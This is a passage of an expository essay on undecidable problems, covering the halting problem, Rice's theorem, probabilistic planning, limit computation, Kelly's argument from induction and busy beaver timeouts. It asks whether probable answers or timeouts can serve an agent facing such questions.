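# Whether probable answers are enough for agents facing undecidable questions

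## Questions that no program can settle in general

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. It took shape in the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined such a procedure precisely and proved that, for some clearly stated families of yes-or-no questions, no procedure always answers correctly. The best-known example is whether a computer program will ever stop running. Others concern arithmetic, word puzzles and whether there is a plan that reaches a goal. An agent that has to act will run into such questions, and it usually either settles for an answer that is probably right or searches for a fixed time and then assumes there is nothing to find. How far this can work depends on exactly what the theorems rule out.

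### The halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows one at a time, starting from some input. In Turing's model, the machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. A finite table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and when it stops. This simple model can carry out any computation that an ordinary programming language can express. Because a program is itself a finite text, one program can take another as its input, as a virus scanner does.

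Some programs halt, which is to say that they stop after finitely many steps. Others run forever. The halting problem is the problem of telling, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. No program solves it, and the standard proof is short:

1. Suppose that a program H does solve it. Given any program p and any input x, H always answers, with "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not.
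2. Build a new program q with H as one of its parts. Given a program p, q uses H to find out whether p would halt with its own text as input. If the answer is "yes", q enters an endless loop. If the answer is "no", q stops at once.
3. Run q on its own text. If H answers "yes", q loops forever and the answer was wrong. If H answers "no", q stops and the answer was wrong again. So there is no such H.

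Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor the proof in that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no program can tell in general whether such a machine will print digits without end, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The question about a given symbol is essentially the halting problem, since any program can be made to print a special symbol just before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

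For any proposed halting checker, the proof also shows how to construct a specific program q on which that checker gives a wrong answer or no answer. Storing the right answer for q by hand produces a new checker, and the same construction gives a new q for that one. Every checker fails on infinitely many cases, because if it failed on only finitely many, a list of corrections would make it perfect.

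### What a run can confirm

The halting problem is semidecidable, which means that a "yes" can always be confirmed in finite time but a "no" may never be confirmed. Anyone who runs a halting program for long enough will see it halt, but a program that has not halted after a million steps may still halt at the next one. No method can confirm every true "no". If one could, running it alongside the program in question would solve the halting problem, because one of the two would eventually finish, and Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in general.

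An observer with a record of a machine's run can sometimes tell that it will never end. If the machine returns to an earlier configuration, with the same memory contents and the same next instruction, it will repeat the cycle forever. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the difficulty lies entirely with programs that neither halt nor repeat a configuration. They describe a program that prints a digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are only finitely many, the program will keep testing larger numbers after the last pair, without printing anything or repeating a configuration.

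Whether a program like this prints infinitely many digits is a harder kind of question than whether it halts. No finite run can confirm that it does, because it may already have printed its last digit, and in general no finite run can confirm that it doesn't. Even a machine that could always get correct answers about halting could not settle every question of this kind. An agent faces such a question when it asks whether a process will keep producing results forever.

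### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, as halting is. A property is semantic if it depends on what the program does rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) gives the example of a program written to recognise prime numbers. Whether it does so correctly is a semantic property. Whether its text contains a "while" loop is not, and can be checked by reading the text.

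The proof turns a checker for any such property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property), and let a be some program that has it. To find out whether a program p halts on input x, we write a program r that runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs a on its own input. If p halts on x, r behaves exactly like a and has the property. If p never halts on x, r loops forever on every input and lacks the property. A perfect checker applied to r would therefore determine whether p halts on x.

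Rice's theorem still leaves many questions about programs answerable. It does not cover whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which can be settled by running the program for that long. The theorem applies to checkers that must handle every possible program, so a checker for a restricted class may still be perfect. Designers of software-checking tools can also choose which kind of error to allow. A tool can flag every faulty program along with some correct ones, or flag only faulty programs and miss a few.

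### Undecidable, uncomputable, independent, intractable

Mathematicians use the word "undecidable" in two senses, which Poonen (2012) distinguishes in *Undecidable problems*. An undecidable problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions for which no single program gives the right answer to every member. The halting problem is such a family, with one question for each pair of program and input. The word is also used for a single statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute, which is called an independent statement here. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of the usual axioms of set theory, provided that those axioms are consistent. Independence is relative to the axioms, so the hypothesis can be proved in one line if it is added as an axiom, but adding axioms cannot make an undecidable problem decidable.

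A function is uncomputable if no single program can produce its value for every input. Every undecidable problem amounts to an uncomputable function with the values "yes" and "no". Other uncomputable functions have numbers as values. For example, the busy beaver function gives the longest running time of any halting program of a given size.

Intractable problems differ from undecidable ones because a correct program exists and always finishes, but on bad cases it takes more time than anyone has. For example, a program can decide whether any statement about whole numbers is true if the statement uses addition but not multiplication, but the time any method needs for the worst statements grows doubly exponentially with their length. If statements can also use multiplication, the problem is undecidable.

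By definition, no single question is undecidable. If one program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them correctly answers whether there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody knows which. The same holds for any finite list of questions. For the million shortest programs, there exists a table with the right halting answer for each, and a trivial program could look up the answers. But the table is hard to build. Running the programs can supply the "halts" entries, but every "never halts" entry needs a proof or a guess, and no mechanical method fills in all the entries correctly as the table grows.

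Although an agent only ever faces finitely many questions, it has to choose its method before seeing the answers. The theorems apply to any general procedure it uses.

Undecidability also limits what can be proved. Suppose a set of axioms is sound, meaning that it proves nothing false, and a program can list its proofs. Then some program runs forever although the axioms can't prove that it does. Otherwise, we could run any program p while searching the list for a proof that p never halts. Either p would halt or the search would find a proof, which would solve the halting problem. The axioms can't prove that the program halts either, because that would be false, so the statement that it never halts is independent of them. Poonen's version of the argument shows that there are infinitely many such programs, because if there were finitely many, the search could look them up in a table and still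 solve the halting problem.

Even the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic prove every true statement that a program halts, because the complete record of a finite run serves as the proof. The true statements they miss are ones saying that a program never halts. Stronger axioms prove more of these, but by the same argument they also miss some, as long as they are sound and a program can list their proofs. A reasoner with fixed axioms of this kind therefore faces some programs that never halt, without being able to prove it. Any opinion it has about whether they halt must rest on something other than proof.

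### Planning as a halting question

Agents can also meet this difficulty when planning. In the general planning problem that Panigrahy and Sharan define, an agent is given states of the world, moves that lead from one state to another, a starting state and a goal. It must find a sequence of moves that reaches the goal or prove that none exists. They turn any halting question into a planning question by treating a program's configurations as states, each step of its execution as a move, and a configuration in which it has halted as the goal. A plan then exists exactly when the program halts. The agent has only one legal move at a time, yet no general method can determine whether its moves will reach the goal.

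Like halting, this planning problem is semidecidable. An agent with finitely many moves at each state can try all plans of one step, then all plans of two steps, and so on. It will eventually find a plan that works if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

Chance makes matters worse. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, considered agents whose actions have random effects, and proved that no program can decide in general whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They start from probabilistic finite automata. Such a device has finitely many states, and each input symbol moves it between states with fixed probabilities. If one reads the symbols as actions, the device becomes a blind agent, which knows the odds but must fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. Let the vector $\pi$ hold the starting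 probabilities, let the matrix $M_i$ hold the transition probabilities of action $i$, and let $f$ be a column of zeros and ones that marks the goal states. The question is whether there is a sequence of actions $i_1, \dots, i_m$, of any length, with

$$\pi^T M_{i_1} M_{i_2} \cdots M_{i_m} f > \lambda .$$

The left side is the probability of ending in a goal state. Computing it for one given sequence takes only routine arithmetic, but there are infinitely many sequences.

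Very small worlds suffice. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs an automaton with seven states for which the problem is undecidable even though only the starting probabilities change from one question to the next. The construction stores text inside the probabilities. It builds on a known undecidable word puzzle, the Post correspondence problem: given a list of word pairs, can one pick pairs in some order, with repetitions allowed, so that the left-hand words joined together spell the same text as the right-hand words? Rote writes the two growing texts $v$ and $w$ as decimal fractions, and each action appends a word to both. Up to a positive factor, the probability of success exceeds 1/7 by

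$$\frac{10^{-2|v|}}{99} - (0.v - 0.w)^2 ,$$

where $|v|$ is the number of digits in $v$. This is positive when the two texts agree and negative when they differ.

For a successful plan, that margin shrinks more than a hundredfold with every further action. In Rote's cases, an agent can avoid the problem by ignoring differences of one in a billion, because only short plans could then matter, but this does not work in general. Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximate versions of the question. Even if an agent is guaranteed that either some plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or every plan succeeds with probability at most 0.01, no program can tell in every case which of the two holds.

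These results come from combining hidden states with plans of unlimited length. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) note in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that the problem must be treated as having an infinite horizon because nobody can bound the length of a solution in advance. The difficulty disappears if the agent always sees which state it is in and all the states are listed explicitly. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports that suitable policies for many such problems can be constructed in polynomial time. If the agent considers only small plans, as in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, the problems become decidable, though many remain intractable.

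Discounting gives a reward less weight the later it comes. Madani and colleagues show that even with discounting, it is undecidable whether some policy earns more than an exact threshold when states are hidden. But for any tolerance an agent chooses, the rewards after some date add up to less than that tolerance, so the agent can compute an approximate answer by comparing policies only up to that date.

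### Does a finite world escape?

One can fairly object, up to a point, that these theorems depend on infinite memory. Turing's tape has no end, but any actual computer has finite memory, and perhaps the universe does too. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ configurations. If it has not halted after that many steps, it must have repeated a configuration, so it will loop forever. Every halting question about such a machine is therefore decidable.

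The bound, however, is of little use. For one kilobyte of memory it comes to about $10^{2466}$ steps. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{36}$ by now. No shortcut always works, either. Panigrahy and Sharan show that a reasoner that never errs can need nearly $n$ steps to rule out that a program halts within $n$ steps. Finite memory therefore makes the problem decidable but still intractable, and an agent that has to stop its search at step $10^{20}$ knows no more about the remaining steps than it would if memory were unlimited.

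Even in a finite world, some questions may be undecidable. Rote's automaton has only seven states and a handful of actions, but its plans can be arbitrarily long and its probabilities are exact. An agent with a limited lifespan avoids this problem because it has only finitely many plans to compare, though with four possible actions and 200 steps there are already more than $10^{120}$ of them. An agent that knows its world is finite, but has no bound on its size, can also face an undecidable problem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether it holds in all finite structures.

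So the finite-world objection succeeds where the agent knows a bound and the bound is small. Elsewhere the agent must accept a method that sometimes gives no answer or a wrong one. This may matter less than it seems, because the theorems concern the worst cases. Panigrahy and Sharan say that a system subject to their results could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Which failures an agent can accept depends on how it will use the answer. Someone who wrongly concludes that a puzzle has no solution only misses a solution, while someone who wrongly concludes that a control program can never enter a dangerous state may cause an accident. Both might have called their conclusion "probably true", but it is not obvious what that would mean, since whether a particular program halts is not a matter of chance.

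## Four meanings of "probably true"

A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. For example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. All the known ones are even, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists. A program could test 3, 5, 7 and so on, and halt if it finds a perfect number. Someone who says that this program "probably" runs forever could mean any of four things.

The speaker may have used an algorithm that tosses coins as it runs and, for every program it receives, answers correctly in, say, 99% of runs. The probability comes from the coin tosses, not from the program, so a second run on the same program might give the opposite answer.

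Or the speaker may have used a method that is right for 99% of the programs in some collection, such as all those of a certain length. The program that searches for an odd perfect number belongs to many collections, and the method may do well on one and badly on another. Even a very high success rate does not show whether this program is an exception.

A method can also be right in the limit. It revises its answer finitely many times and settles on the right one, without signalling that it has finished. Strictly speaking, this involves no probability, but people often accept it where they cannot have certainty, for example when they trust science to correct its mistakes eventually.

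Finally, "probably true" can describe the speaker's degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident she is in a statement. A mathematician who assigns 0.99 to "this program never halts" is describing her own state of mind. Others can check whether she is calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the statements she rates at 0.99 turn out to be true.

A guarantee about coin flips or limits means little unless it covers every program at once. If there is no odd perfect number, an algorithm that always answers "never halts" is right in every run about the program that searches for one.

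### Coin flips and prime numbers

Coin flips work very well for testing whether a large number is prime. The usual method is the Miller–Rabin test, which Michael Rabin developed in 1980 from an earlier method of Gary Miller's. To test an odd number $n$, write $n - 1 = 2^s d$ with $d$ odd. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Pick a whole number $a$ between 1 and $n-1$ at random.
2. Compute the remainder of $a^d$ on division by $n$. If it is 1 or $n-1$, then $n$ passes the round.
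3. Otherwise square the remainder, reduce it again, and repeat this up to $s-1$ times. If $n-1$ turns up, $n$ passes. If it never does, $n$ is composite, that is, not prime.

A prime passes every round. If $n$ is prime, then by Fermat's little theorem $a^{n-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and $n-1$. The repeated squaring must therefore either start at 1 or reach $n-1$ just before it first reaches 1.

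The number 221 is composite, since it equals 13 × 17. Here $220 = 4 \times 55$. With $a = 2$, the remainders are 128 and then 30, so the test shows that 221 is composite. With $a = 21$, they are 200 and then 220, so 221 passes even though it is not prime. Only six of the 220 possible choices of $a$ let 221 pass. Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the choices let any given odd composite number pass. The rounds are independent, so a composite number passes $k$ of them with probability at most $4^{-k}$. This is less than one in a million after ten rounds and less than one in $10^{30}$ after fifty.

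The bound concerns the random choices of $a$, not the probability that $n$ is composite. Among odd numbers near $2^{1024}$, only about one in 355 is prime. If every composite passed a single round a quarter of the time, about 88 composites would pass for each prime, so a number that had passed one round would still almost certainly be composite. After ten rounds, only about one composite would remain for every 3,000 primes. In practice, most composites fail much sooner than the bound requires. But calculating the probability that a particular number is prime from an error rate always requires some estimate of how common primes are.

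Primality is decidable, because a program can try every possible divisor. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a reasonably fast test that uses no randomness and never errs. The random choices in the Miller–Rabin test save time on a question that an ordinary program could answer anyway.

### Fair coins compute nothing new

Nothing similar is possible for halting. In 1956 de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, compared ordinary machines with machines that can toss coins. Their co-authors were Norman Shapiro and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Suppose that a program with a fair coin gives the right answer to every question in some family with probability greater than one half. Then, they proved, an ordinary program can answer every question in the family correctly, with no chance of error. It works like this:

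1. For $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, list all $2^t$ possible sequences of $t$ tosses, and run the coin-tossing program for $t$ steps on each. In $t$ steps it can use at most $t$ tosses.
2. For each answer, work out the share of sequences on which the program has stopped with that answer. Where it is still running, count nothing.
3. As soon as the share of one answer exceeds one half, give that answer and stop.

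An answer's share at stage $t$ is the probability that the coin-tossing program gives it within $t$ steps. This share never falls as $t$ grows, and it approaches the answer's total probability. The right answer has a total probability above one half, so its share eventually exceeds one half. The wrong answers together have a total probability below one half, so no wrong answer's share ever reaches one half.

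For example, with three tosses the program might have answered "yes" on three of the eight sequences and "no" on one, and still be running on the other four. With four tosses, those answers cover six "yes" sequences and two "no" sequences out of sixteen. If three more sequences now end in "yes", the "yes" count is nine out of sixteen, and the answer is "yes".

A coin-tossing halting checker that was right more than half the time on every program would therefore give us a perfect halting checker, which does not exist. Applying the three steps of the halting proof to any coin-tossing checker, in place of H, gives a program q that does the opposite of any answer the checker gives with probability above one half. The checker is right about q at most half the time, so running it many times and taking the majority answer doesn't help.

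The conversion is extremely slow because a program that uses 100 coin tosses has about $10^{30}$ sequences to go through. It is still an open question whether every fast algorithm that uses coin tosses has a fast equivalent without them.

A fair coin tossed forever almost certainly produces a sequence that no program can print, so coin tosses do go beyond ordinary computation. But because nobody can choose which sequence comes out, nobody can use the coin to answer a question fixed in advance.

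The proof depends on being able to calculate the probability of each sequence of tosses. With a fair coin, all sequences of the same length are equally probable. If the coin lands heads one time in three, a sequence with $h$ heads in $t$ tosses has probability $(1/3)^h(2/3)^{t-h}$, and the proof still works with these probabilities as weights. It works for any bias whose digits some program can print.

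A coin with an uncomputable bias could let an algorithm answer halting questions. Suppose all programs are numbered, and the coin's probability of heads is a decimal fraction $0.d_1d_2d_3\dots$, where $d_i$ is 6 if the $i$-th program halts and 3 if it never does. An algorithm can estimate this probability by counting heads. About $100^i$ tosses are enough to find the first $i$ digits with 99% confidence, so the algorithm can answer any halting question correctly with high probability. No ordinary program can imitate it, because no program can calculate the coin's bias. The theorem still holds in the sense that all the uncomputable information was in the coin from the start. The coin would also have little practical use, because the tenth program alone would take about $10^{20}$ tosses, and an agent could never establish from a finite number of tosses that it had this coin rather than one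 with a computable bias very close to it.

### Right in the end

Although no program can solve the halting problem, with or without fair coins, a very simple one gets every halting question right in the limit. It runs the program in question and answers "never halts" at each step, until the program halts, if it does. Then it changes its answer to "halts". More formally, let $g(p,t)$ be 1 if program $p$ has halted within $t$ steps, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can compute $g$ by running $p$ for $t$ steps, and

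$$h(p) = \lim_{t \to \infty} g(p,t)$$

is 1 exactly when $p$ halts. The answer is always right in the end, and it changes at most once.

Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently introduced this kind of computation in 1965. Putnam called it "trial and error predicates" and Gold called it "limiting recursion". Putnam pointed out that if we always accept the latest answer, we make only finitely many mistakes, but we are never sure that we have made the last one. In the search for an odd perfect number, the answer has been "never halts" since the first step. If such a number exists, that answer is wrong and will stay wrong until the search reaches the number, but until then an observer sees exactly what they would see if no such number existed and the answer were right.

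No program can signal in every case that its answer is final, or calculate in advance how long the wait will be, because either would solve the halting problem.

Some questions take more revisions. To find out whether program $p$ halts while program $q$ runs forever, an agent can start with "no", change to "yes" if $p$ halts, and change back if $q$ halts as well. To find out how many of ten programs halt, it can report how many have halted so far, a number that can change up to ten times.

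Even this method fails on other questions, such as whether a program prints infinitely many digits. Suppose some procedure could determine this in the limit for every program. We could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own text, printing a digit whenever the current answer is "finitely many" and nothing while the answer is "infinitely many". If the procedure settles on "finitely many", the program prints forever, and if it settles on "infinitely many", the program stops printing. Either way the final answer is wrong, so an agent facing a question of this kind cannot count on being right even in the end.

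### Kelly's argument from induction

Philosophers have long discussed a similar situation in empirical science. Bread has nourished people so far, and this seems to justify the expectation that it will go on doing so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts, David Hume questioned such inferences in 1739. The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks that uncomputability presents us with the same problem. Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, recommends that we respond to it in the same way. His case, put together from this work and related statements of his research programme, runs as follows:

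1. "This program never halts" and "bread will never cease to nourish" have the same logical form. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology* puts it, both are refutable but not verifiable. A single counterexample refutes them, but no finite number of favourable cases establishes them.
2. It does not matter where the cases come from. An inquirer can work out the steps of a computation in her head, while for bread she has to consult the world, but in both cases she only ever gets through a finite part.
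3. No method can answer all questions of this form infallibly, whether they are formal or empirical.
4. A procedure is justified if we can show that no other method could do better. Kelly, in *Kevin T. Kelly*, his university homepage, takes this principle from theoretical computer science.
5. In empirical inquiry, many people accordingly accept methods that converge to the truth without ever announcing that they have reached it.
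6. We should therefore accept such methods for uncomputable formal problems too.

Kelly adds that preferring simple answers, a policy known as Ockham's razor, is useful in both domains. The ten programs show why. Suppose two have halted, and a method changes its answer from "two" to "three" before a third does. If no third program ever halts, the method has to return to "two" to be right in the limit. But a third program may halt just after it returns, and then it has to change to "three" again. It has revised its answer three times, where simple counting would have revised it once.

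The mathematics behind the argument is undisputed, and it was not new. A reviewer of the journal version, *Uncomputability* (2004), thought the comparison would not surprise computability theorists. Kelly credits the basic idea to Putnam and Gold, and his own addition is the recommendation.

Premise 2 is the easiest to doubt. Bayesians, who identify rationality with well-ordered degrees of belief, usually hold that we can be excused for not knowing whether the sun will rise, but not for failing to know a logical consequence of what we already know. In *Kevin Kelly*, a longer account of his research, Kelly replies with the example of a computer whose cursor has been blinking for an hour. The answer could still appear in the next second, so the person waiting is in much the same position as someone waiting for the sun to rise.

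This seems right for someone who only watches the screen. But she could also read the program. If it has returned to an earlier configuration, or if she can prove from its text that it never stops, she can know that it will run forever. She has no comparable way to know about bread. The analogy therefore holds fully only for programs that remain unsettled after she has looked for proofs. The results on unprovable statements imply that there are always some of these, so Kelly's argument still applies to them, though not to every program.

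A more serious difficulty is that a method that is eventually right can still give any answer today. A method that answers "halts" about every program for the first $10^{100}$ steps, and only then starts to behave sensibly, also converges to the truth in every case. If convergence were all that mattered, we would have no reason to prefer a method that is sensible from the start over any period that could matter to us.

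Kelly (2005) gives a partial reply in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, arguing that we should prefer simple theories because doing so keeps down the number of reversals of opinion before convergence. The absurd method is worse by this standard. It reverses itself once on programs that never halt, where the sensible method never does, and twice on programs that halt after step $10^{100}$, where the sensible method does so once. By this standard, then, we should say "never halts" today about a program that is still running.

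But it gives the same advice about every such program. One such program counts to $10^{100}$ and then stops. The sensible method will be wrong about it for longer than any computer will run, although anyone who reads the code can immediately see that it halts. A method that also searches for proofs would get this case right almost immediately, with no additional reversals. Counting reversals does not distinguish between the two methods, because it ignores how long an error lasts. It also doesn't estimate how likely the current answer is to be right.

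How much this matters depends on what the agent can undo. If it can act as though the program never halts, and easily reverse that action if the program does halt, then a method that revises its answer at most once limits the agent to one reversal. But if the agent must make an irreversible choice by Friday, the guarantee doesn't help, and the agent needs some other kind of evidence about whether its answer on Friday is correct.

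### Combining conclusions

Proof has an advantage over all of this that becomes clear once an agent draws more than one conclusion. A valid deduction from true premises has a true conclusion, which can serve as a premise for the next deduction, and after a million steps the result is still true. High probability does not carry over in this way. If each of $n$ conclusions is true with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, all that follows is

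$$P(\text{all } n \text{ are true}) \ge 1 - n\varepsilon .$$

The reason is that they fail to be all true only if at least one is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the $n$ separate probabilities of error. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the figures are:

| Number of conclusions | Guaranteed probability that all are true | Probability if the errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
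| 10 | 90% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% |
| 500 | 0% | 0.7% |

The probability that all 100 conclusions are true can actually be zero. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, but they cannot all lose. Kelly describes the paradox this creates for someone who believes outright whatever is probable enough, since they would believe that each ticket loses and also that some ticket wins. An agent that stores probable conclusions as plain facts can end up with contradictory beliefs in the same way, even if each belief was reasonable.

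An agent that reasons deductively from uncertain premises can still reach improbable conclusions. An argument that needs 100 premises, each with a probability of 99%, can be valid and still have a conclusion that is almost certainly false. A conclusion that rests on 1,000 equally probable premises is guaranteed a probability of at least 99% only if each premise has a probability of at least 99.999%.

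This is only a small problem for coin flips, because more flips quickly reduce the chance of error. Someone who puts a million composite numbers through twenty rounds of the Miller–Rabin test each has less than one chance in a million of mistaking even one of them for a prime. With four times as many numbers, one more round each would keep the chance that low. Repetition doesn't help when the probability is a degree of belief. A mathematician who is 99% confident that there are no odd perfect numbers would need new evidence or a proof to become more confident.

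Answers that are right in the limit combine better in one respect. For any finite list of programs, all the answers are right from the time the last one settles. But nobody can tell when that has happened, and for the list of all programs it never happens, because at every step some programs that will eventually halt are still running.

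## What a search that runs out of time shows

If an agent runs a program for a million steps and it doesn't halt, this proves only that the program doesn't halt within a million steps. If a planner tries every plan of up to twenty moves and none reaches the goal, this proves only that no plan that short works. To conclude that the program never halts, or that no plan exists, the agent also needs to know the most steps the program could take if it does halt, or the most moves the shortest plan could need if there is one.

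### The perfect timeout

A timeout is the number of steps after which an agent stops a search or simulation and gives an answer anyway. For programs of any given size, there is a timeout that never leads to a wrong answer. The size of a Turing machine is usually measured by its number of states, and only finitely many machines have $n$ states and two tape symbols. Among those that halt when started on a blank tape, the longest run takes BB($n$) steps, a number called the busy beaver value. Any $n$-state machine still running after BB($n$) steps will run forever.

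The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced busy beavers in 1962 as a simple example of an uncomputable function. If a program could compute BB($n$) for every $n$, we could settle any halting question by running the machine for that many steps. An upper bound would work too, so no program can compute one for every $n$ either. Any formula that sets a timeout from a program's size therefore sets it too short for some sizes, and in fact for all sizes beyond some point.

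The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value twenty years later, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after exactly that many steps. The hard part was showing that no halting five-state machine runs longer, which meant proving that every machine still running at that point never halts. The collaboration reduced the 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant variants, such as machines that differ only in instructions they never reach. It then applied a series of programs called deciders,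 each of which can determine whether the machines in some family halt. Most of the deciders look for a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration but no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave. A machine with such a set never halts, even if it never repeats a configuration.

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One enters an infinite loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine one step at a time. The collaboration checked the whole argument in the proof assistant Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter on this research, a translation into a second proof assistant, Lean, was complete by 25 July. Marcelo Fornet had used the AI system Claude to translate most of it.

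The number 47,176,870 is now known to be a perfect timeout for five-state machines, and a modern computer can easily run a machine for that many steps. But the proof had to determine whether each of these machines halts, so nobody needed the timeout once it was proven.

### Six states and more

Before the proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that the 1989 machine was the winner, because nobody had found a better one in thirty years. He was right, but the same reasoning would have failed for six states. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a machine found in June 2010 that halts after more than $10^{36{,}534}$ steps. Nobody beat it for almost twelve years, until Pavel Kropitz found one in May 2022 whose running time exceeds a tower of fifteen tens ($10^{10^{10^{\cdots}}}$). Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a single contributor broke the record twice within nine days in June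 2025. The first machine runs for more steps than a tower of eleven million tens, and the second runs far longer. Nobody can simulate such machines step by step, so researchers prove rules that summarise enormous numbers of steps at once, and then apply the rules.

On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines were still undecided, counting equivalent machines once. All had run for $10^{13}$ steps without halting, more than 200,000 times the perfect timeout for five-state machines. Heuristic arguments suggest that some will eventually halt and that others, including one called Antihydra, never will. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of a recent rise in the number of machines solved to AI solvers.

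Larger machines can encode famous problems. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and researchers have built a 25-state machine that halts exactly if this is false. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running that machine, although no computer could run it for long enough. Another machine, with 748 states, halts exactly if ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory, is inconsistent. BB(748) is a perfect timeout for machines of this size, but ZF, if consistent, cannot prove its value. Doing so would let ZF prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

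### From a timeout to a probability

An agent without a perfect timeout might still hope for one that is usually right. Suppose it draws a program at random from some population in which a share $p$ of the programs halt, and that a share $S$ of those halting programs are still running at time $T$. Two kinds of program are then still running at $T$: those that will halt later, which make up a share $pS$ of the population, and those that never halt, which make up $1-p$. The chance that a program still running at $T$ will halt is therefore

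$$\frac{pS}{pS + 1 - p}.$$

If $p = 0.5$ and $S = 0.001$, then out of a million programs, 500,000 never halt and 500 halt after $T$. So 500,500 programs are still running at $T$, and 500 of them, or about 0.1%, will halt.

*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Cristian Calude and Michael Stay, describes a toy machine that accepts eight three-bit programs. Two halt at step 1, four halt at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt. After five steps, six programs are still running and four of them will halt, so the chance that a running program will halt is two thirds. The formula gives the same result, with $p = 3/4$ and $S = 2/3$. After step 16, $S$ is zero, and any program still running will never halt.

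The answer also depends heavily on $p$. If $S$ is still 0.001 but 99% of the programs in the population halt, the chance that a program still running will halt rises to 9%. If 99.9% halt, the chance is about 50%. An agent that deals mostly with programs written to finish, such as ordinary software, therefore needs a much smaller $S$ than one that deals with arbitrary programs.

$S$ is harder to estimate. An agent can get a good estimate of $pS + 1 - p$, the denominator of the formula, by running a large random sample of programs for $T$ steps and counting how many are still running. But this count doesn't separate programs that halt later from those that never halt. Suppose 30% are still running at $T$, and 29.9% at a thousand times $T$. Then at least 0.1% of the programs halt after $T$, but these figures are consistent with all 30% halting eventually. Running the programs longer can raise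 the lower limit, but the agent still won't know how many of the remaining programs will halt.

For five-state machines, we could work out both numbers from the completed list of which machines halt and when. For larger populations, an agent must either prove something about the remaining programs or assume something about how running times are distributed.

### Calude's distributions

Calude and Stay make such an assumption. They choose a computable probability distribution over running times and treat the time at which a program halts as a random draw from it. Because the distribution is computable, we can calculate how large a time $T$ must be for the probability of a draw beyond $T$ to fall below any chosen $2^{-k}$. In this framework, an $N$-bit program that has not halted by $T$ has a probability of less than $2^{-k}$ of ever halting.

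One of their examples shows how much the result depends on the assumption. They give step $i$ a weight of $2^{-i}$, divided by the running time of the $i$-th program in a fixed list, and scale the weights to add to one. Their theorem implies that $T$ need only exceed $k$ by a constant that depends on the machine, so each further halving of the probability of error takes just one more step, however long the program is. The probabilities are correct for running times drawn from that distribution, but there is no reason to expect the running times of actual programs to follow it.

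Calude and Stay's second argument for the approach concerns the times at which programs can halt. If an $N$-bit program halts after $t$ steps, "run this program and count its steps" describes $t$ in only slightly more than $N$ bits. When $t$ is much larger than $2^N$, this description is far shorter than $t$ written out in full. Such numbers are called compressible, and they are rare because there are few short descriptions. Calude and Stay conclude that an $N$-bit program that has run for somewhat more than $2^{2N}$ steps can halt only at a compressible time, and that the share of times that are compressible tends to zero at a rate we can calculate.

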